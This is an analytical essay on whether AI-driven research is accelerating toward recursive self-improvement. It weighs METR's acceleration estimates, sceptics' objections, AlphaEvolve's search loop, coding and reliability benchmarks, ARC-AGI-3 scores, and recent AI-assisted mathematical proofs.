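So a shortage of human managers no longer looks like a firm limit. The similarity of the copies may be a more lasting limit, and Understanding AI also warns of groupthink in swarms. A good test would give the same unsolved research problems to teams of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand agents. If each larger team solved many problems that smaller ones could not, even with more time, both Lambert and Naam would be wrong about parallel work.

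### Whether the rate has risen

Naam also argued in September that AI had reached a higher level, with no sign yet that progress was accelerating. He wrote this before METR published its 5 November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and even the lower end is a serious problem for the claim that nothing has accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

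Responding in the November post, Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but says that much of the gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites Imas and Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. If Anthropic was catching up, it should slow down once it has drawn level, whereas if AI is responsible, the gains should continue and the industry's best models should start improving faster as other companies adopt similar tools.

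Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among other sceptics who found METR's results less convincing. These sceptics similarly objected that the public report lacked rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both men work for competitors of Anthropic but were speaking for themselves.

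METR partly answers the objection about spending. According to the passage Smith quotes, its investigators were confident that the acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. But companies also spend money on experiments, staff and data, any of which could speed up progress.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that omitting them makes METR's work harder to check. Both points are reasonable, but without the details outsiders cannot separate AI's contribution from the contributions of money and people.

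McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Naam could accept all of METR's report and still hold that the loop is too weak to run away, since a doubling with people in charge is a strong case of his type 1, but he could not also claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration. If the best public models from several companies improved faster for a year or more while spending grew no faster than before, neither catch-up nor money could explain the faster progress.

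### What success with an automatic checker can show

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it does not address the objection that these are the wrong tasks to look at. Critics who raise this objection argue that being superhuman at problems with checkable answers does not show that AI will soon be superhuman at AI research.

Naam accepts the first half of that step. He thinks narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics, where practice problems are unlimited and automatic checkers are almost perfect. He points out that outside these fields, even the best models need far more training data than people, struggle to learn from experience, and fail at tasks people find easy.

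Lambert explains why AI research might fall partly outside these fields. An agent can repeatedly adjust a small model to lower its test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But researchers have long known that a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, a skill that no single score measures. He recalls similar excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for designing models automatically, but AutoML never changed his job.

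The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in an essay that Smith quotes. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at, because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In his account, wherever AI could check its answers and practise thousands of times, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He believes AI research can be checked in the same way.

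Patel is partly right. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster. But the benefits of some training methods may appear only in large experiments, and a company then has to judge qualities that no benchmark covers. So Patel and his opponents disagree mainly about how much of AI research is easy to check.

The same question arises about training data. Where no automatic checker can grade a model's own attempts, AI would have to learn much more from each example than it does now. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that will probably take new methods. An AI that excelled at research could conceivably discover them, so the data shortage might be temporary.

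Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a more fundamental objection: language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not give a system an adequate model of the physical world. His argument undermines forecasts in which today's methods lead directly to a machine that can do everything. It is weaker against a software explosion, since AI might become very good at programming and experimenting with models while remaining poor at understanding physical objects. Such AI might even help invent the different kind of system LeCun wants. He would be proved wrong if language models learned unfamiliar physical tasks as quickly as people do.

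Gary Marcus, who has focused on reliability for many years, argues that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, so strong average scores hide serious errors. This objection matters most for long unsupervised projects, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil weeks of work, and less where tests catch mistakes, as they do in much of programming. Marcus would be wrong about research if AI systems could finish unfamiliar projects lasting weeks with errors no more frequent or serious than those of a good human team.

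### What the "self" is

Salvaggio questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Today's agents are many instances of one trained model, and he argues that if they work mainly from their own output, they converge on the same few tasks. Each automated step also needs some signal to replace human judgement, and he believes a model cannot yet supply equally good signals for every part of its own development. He cites case studies in which AI agents did the engineering for a research project but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

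This is a good argument against a sealed system that learns only from itself, but AI companies do not run such systems. An experiment can produce a result that no copy of the model expected, and human researchers can redirect stuck agents. The objection therefore applies mainly to full automation. It would fail if agents worked for months towards a vague goal, with no human feedback, and kept finding useful improvements of different kinds.

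François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his benchmarks of abstract reasoning, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its environment. In his view, people owe most of their abilities to their bodies, culture and tools, so a better brain alone would not make them limitlessly capable. He also argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress has been roughly linear despite a rapidly growing number of scientists.

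Chollet's comparison with science depends on how one measures scientific progress, and there is no agreed scale. His point about environments is stronger for fields such as medicine than for software. An AI agent that studies AI works with code, data and chips, and it can modify the code and data directly. If AI inside a data centre kept making faster progress on its own design with no new data, tools or hardware from outside, that would be strong evidence against his view.

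James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in March 2026, expect an intelligence explosion, but a plural and social one, with no single machine that leaves everyone else behind. They argue against Good's picture of one ultraintelligent machine that designs the next. Progress could still be fast under their view. The workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues describe would itself be a kind of society, and it could make years of progress in months. The speed might depend on how much of the work still requires people, who cannot think or reach agreement much faster than they do now. If one company's system pulled far ahead of all the others with little outside help, Good's picture would have been more accurate.

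## How AI search makes discoveries, and whether the ability carries over

Some of AI's discoveries came from systems that engineers built for narrow search. Others came from general models that practised on checkable problems during training and then worked on new ones largely by themselves. Critics who discount AI's discoveries because a program can check them usually have the narrow systems in mind. A discovery by a general model is harder to dismiss as narrow, but it doesn't prove that the model is equally good at vague tasks.

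### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a clear example of narrow search with a language model. Its forerunners were AlphaTensor, which learned by trial and reward to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, and FunSearch, in which a language model evolved short functions. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes the automatic checker, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.
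2. The system picks a parent program from its pool, plus a few other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit to the parent's code.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through the checker. It can start with easy tests, so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
5. The new program joins the pool with its score. The pool favours high scorers but also preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.
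6. The system goes back to step 2, and repeats the cycle thousands of times.

Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible network of points and lines with a certain property. The checker runs the candidate program to produce a network, tests whether it has the property, and returns its size as the score. A mistaken idea from the language model does little harm, because the resulting program scores badly and the search moves on to other programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying variation and the checker testing fitness.

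AlphaEvolve's search does, however, rely on its earlier results and on the strength of its model. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the better programs it had already found. They were also worse when a single small model proposed all the edits. FunSearch needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and improves as the underlying model improves. Progress in general models therefore also improves this kind of narrow search.

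On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The method doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still do an important part of the work. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries, and advised on how to make them scorable by the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would steer the search towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve automates the search for an answer, but someone must first define what a good answer is, and in AI research that can be much of the difficulty.

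### What a faster kernel is worth

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and one of its discoveries made Gemini's training faster. This is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a specialised program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes. The checker measured how long the kernel took on real chips. To make sure that the rule worked generally, the engineers kept half of their examples out of the search and tested the rule on them.

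Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the new rule sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures are enough to estimate how much of the training time the kernel took up in the first place. If f is the kernel's share of training time and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

share of training time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

A 23% speed-up usually means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, which cuts its running time by about 19%. For that to save 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the total. Neither the paper nor the announcement specifies whether "23%" has this usual meaning or means 23% less running time, in which case the kernel's share was about 4.3%. Rounding in the 1% figure creates more uncertainty than this ambiguity, because if the true saving was anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could have been between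 about 3% and 8%.

So even an infinitely fast kernel would probably have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Ten such improvements in a row, each making the kernel 1.23 times as fast as before, would make it almost eight times as fast but cut total training time by just 4.7%. This is Amdahl's law again, because the rest of training would take as long as before. If AlphaEvolve had instead made every part of training 1.23 times as fast, training time would have fallen by 19%. To drive an explosion, AI would have to keep finding improvements across the whole pipeline, including the parts nobody has written a checker for.

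AlphaEvolve made other, similar gains. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. It also removed unnecessary parts from a chip circuit, although other design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months.

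METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes a more recent example from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a component that increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If the company can generate 15% more text on the same chips, it can run about 15% more AI researchers. That is a much larger gain than a 1% saving, but it is still a single gain, and human engineers have long found improvements of this size. Such results would be almost as likely if progress were fast and steady, so they are weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

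AlphaEvolve's effect on engineers' time may matter more than its effect on the chips. According to Novikov and colleagues, optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's announcement put the engineering time at weeks. Either is a large speed-up for one task, and it frees engineers for the parts of the work that AlphaEvolve cannot do.

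### General models that do their own searching

AlphaEvolve's discoveries stay in its pool of programs, and the language model itself learns nothing from them. Novikov and colleagues suggested training the next generation of models on what the search had found. The newer approach does something similar by making the checker part of training.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a developer collects problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematical exercises with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model tries each problem several times, writing out its reasoning. A program marks the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model may pick up general habits, such as checking an intermediate result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Unlike AlphaEvolve's pool of programs,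 those habits remain available when the model works on a different problem.

The timing fits the idea that this training made a difference. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that had memorised so much had not, as far as he knew, made a single new discovery, but by 2026 they had made many. METR suggests the shift to training on checkable rewards as one possible explanation, but has not tested it against others, such as larger models or heavier spending on attempts.

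Someone using a model of this kind doesn't have to write a checker or a starting program. Anthropic's prompt to Claude Mythos Preview amounted to a request to find a vulnerability in a program. The company reported that engineers with no formal security training made such requests in the evening and had a working attack by morning. METR warns that a result from a simple prompt may still depend on a good deal of expertise, because experts may have chosen the problem, designed the training or verified the result.

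This makes narrow search harder to distinguish from general capability. A general model that works on a problem for hours also produces and discards many candidate answers, much as AlphaEvolve does. But it decides what to try next, writes its own tests and judges when it has finished, and the same model can draft a contract or repair a website. The discovery alone therefore doesn't show whether narrow search or general capability produced it. It helps to know how many attempts people ran, who picked the successful one, and how closely the problem resembled those in training.

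Researchers don't yet know how far training on checkable answers improves a model's other abilities, and Chan and colleagues regard this as the key question about training data.

One reason to expect a difference is that an unreliable model can be very good at making discoveries with a perfect checker but almost useless without one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one out of every thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will find the success. Without a checker, somebody has to read 5,000 plausible attempts to find the five or so that are right.

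### Code that passes the tests

Programming is a good way to measure the difference because it has both automated tests and people who decide whether code is good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, an AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests determine whether it solves the problem. In the real projects, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to accept the patch.

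For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scored 50% if maintainers would accept its patches for 34% of the problems.

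Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainer scores also appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this result is uncertain. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't establish whether the gap is growing.

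Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Better tests could have caught many of those failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found little sign of this in its sample, where the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems it checked.

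The differences between models are better evidence of whether skill carries over. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems, 61 and 63 out of 95, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Evidently, a model that learns to pass tests doesn't automatically learn to write good code. But models can improve at things the tests don't measure, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. That improvement may have required separate training, but the study cannot show whether it did.

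METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may be smaller today. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch from this benchmark to a different one because models had increasingly seen its test problems during training.

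### Succeeding every time

When no checker filters out failures, a model's consistency and its ability to notice its own mistakes matter much more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried every task five times, with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

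Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's more open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong, but say other differences between the benchmarks could explain the pattern. The models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

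Their measure of consistency needs careful reading. If p is the share of the five attempts that succeed, a task scores

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five has become far more useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Reliability scores can therefore stay flat even when models make large practical progress.

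The results on confidence are more directly relevant to research without a checker. Newer models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the most recent models are worse at it. A model that could reliably pick out its own failures could act as its own checker, making a thousand attempts at a problem and showing a researcher only the good ones.

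Both benchmarks have definite right answers, so the study measures how reliable the models are on general tasks, not how well they judge vague ones. The study also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and the same models might have been more reliable with a different set. Still, the results help explain how AI can solve research problems that experts couldn't, while companies still supervise it on ordinary work.

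### Games without instructions

The best evidence that skills carry over comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players start without being told the rules or the goal. They have to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games therefore lack the clear problem statement that AlphaEvolve depends on.

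When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people with no training could solve all the games, while the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised April figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such a rapid rise on unfamiliar games would be surprising if training on checkable answers produced only narrow skills.

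The scoring rule makes the rise look steeper than the change in ability, though. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each completed level depends on the square of the player's efficiency:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs five times as many actions as the human comparison scores 4%. If it needs twice as many, it scores 25%, and if it matches the human, 100%. The comparison is demanding because it is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean Astra is about two-thirds as good as an ordinary person.

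Memory had a large effect too. A model plays the games through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it can remember. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only brief notes, and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

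With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9%. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. But the low scores in spring were partly due to models losing track of their reasoning, so the underlying ability probably grew less abruptly than the scores.

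A harness can also make a model look more general than it is. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a custom harness built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That distinction is sensible, and by that standard OpenAI's memory settings are fair and Astra's 99.9% is a real achievement. With those settings, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

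A harder objection is that the newest models may have practised on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, though there is no evidence that the company trained it on the test games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It quickly recognised common game mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results would fit practice on one type of puzzle better than a broad gain in reasoning. The same doubt may apply to Astra, which came out two months later.

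Astra's play shows that it can handle vagueness when a game follows fixed rules and responds immediately to every move. In a separate test that let it write code, it met a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote programs to find a route, fight and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The fixed rules and immediate responses let Astra use this last program to check its understanding of the game automatically.

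A maintainer's standards are much harder to discover in this way. The programming task was clear from the start, but the quality of the result depended partly on judgement, and the agents received no feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the goal is unknown but the feedback is clear. An AI researcher often has both a loose aim and slow feedback, learning only months later whether the work was useful. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games do not capture the open-endedness of the real world and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It is now exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement directly.

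## What the recent mathematical and scientific discoveries show

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Such problems have a clear goal, but a solver may get no feedback until the proof is complete. Discoveries in other sciences are harder to compare. Experts or software can at least establish whether a proof is correct, but as METR notes, no single number measures the work of most physicists, chemists and biologists, so their peers have to judge its quality.

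They also need to establish whether it is new. In October 2025, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues these problems online, pointed out that the model had only found solutions in published papers. The executive who made the claim deleted his post. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians but is a different skill from solving the problems.

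### Conjectures that AI disproved

Seven months later, Bloom helped to confirm a real discovery. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. This matters to theorists, but the extra factor n^0.014 is tiny in practice, doubling only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^21.

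OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them published a shorter version that people can follow. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by other mathematicians. The model therefore used existing ideas to settle a problem that specialists had not managed to solve with them.

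A later project also checked the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an 18-page argument became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the code had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The disproof is secure, but its cost is unclear because AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results.

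The next major result came from a model that Anthropic sells to the public. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone locally. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* describes the conjecture as the claim that the map can then also be undone globally. Claude's map, in three dimensions, has a constant non-zero determinant but sends different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone globally. The two-dimensional case remains open.

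A computer can check this counterexample quickly by calculating the determinant and confirming that two inputs give the same output, so the problem suited narrow search, although a general model found the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other people published Lean checks the same day. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

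Two more results solve problems on mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. METR credits Liam Price, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with solving Problem 44. The result shows that deleting half of the possible remainders for each of many primes does not always leave only a small share of the whole numbers up to some limit.

In the other result, GPT-6 Astra constructed a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as desired. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is sofic. Astra's example answers half of Green's Problem 100, but the other half, about a related property, remains open. Green had not yet marked either problem as solved when METR compiled its list.

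OpenAI also released ten results in mathematics and computer science at the start of August. A reader of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) wondered how many problems OpenAI had tried before solving one. The results came with Lean proofs, but noze noted that peer review had not begun. A paper with a correct proof can also give too little credit to earlier work. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complained that OpenAI had cited relevant research poorly.

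### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can develop a mathematical singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. The proof covers the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules count this as a solution, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company does not intend to claim the prize.

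The solution took a lot of computing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that work began on 1 September with a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at a time, and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

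OpenAI chose the problem after hearing rumours about other people's work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were finishing a related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all such allegations. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

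Even if nothing leaked, the rumours were useful. A mathematician who hears that someone has solved a famous problem learns that a solution is within reach, which makes it more sensible to spend millions of dollars looking for one. OpenAI's agents still had to find a proof, but people had already made the difficult decision about where to direct them.

A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof are different arguments. It also proved that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in translating ordinary mathematical writing into code, although people can still check a particular translation. The theorem may hold despite the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have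 found two distinct proofs. But the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof, which is the one people would study. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and independent researchers were still checking the solution in October.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the two had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

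### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which many consider the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any large limit stays very close to the value given by a simple formula. The announced proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis that many other theorems assume.

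Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet explain. He warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he did not say which version of Claude he used.

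The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read through. Early news reports described it as unconfirmed, but volunteers finished checking it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
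2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and not something that merely resembles it.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found no errors or hidden assumptions, so a serious mistake is very unlikely.

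Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but does not itself fully prove any of them. A shortened Lean proof appeared on 25 November.

### Hundreds of results at once

Between these two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, which solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly all of the results in response to a single prompt. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. These discoveries therefore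 needed far less computing and organisation than the Navier–Stokes proof.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives roughly 9%, but this isn't a proper success rate, because a group can contain several results and some results are only partial progress. Still, knowing the total is far more informative than having a list of successes alone. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had already urged AI companies to disclose the models, prompts and computing behind their results.

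OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, but experts still need to read others. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned in an open letter that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Their concern was partly about understanding. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes an October lecture in which Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

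On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, and outsiders can examine two of them. One extends the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third claims to prove part of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has kept its 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so for now this claim should count for very little as evidence.

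### A test that counts the failures

Announcements of this kind tend to report successes but not failures, as Tao has pointed out. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the resulting evidence "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solved problems could come from twenty attempts or twenty thousand. The announcements may also leave out the cost, the guidance the model received, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

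Unreported failures can even make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems people give it. If they try 100 problems one month and 1,000 the next, the number of announcements rises from about one to about ten, although the model hasn't improved.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the list of problems in advance and reported every result. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help or internet access, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. An attempt ended when it had cost $300 or run for 72 hours.

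A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or about 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This is the best controlled evidence on how often AI can solve important open problems, and the results are much more modest than the announcements suggest. At $300 an attempt and Astra's success rate, a solution would cost about $10,000 on average, which is still cheap for an important result.

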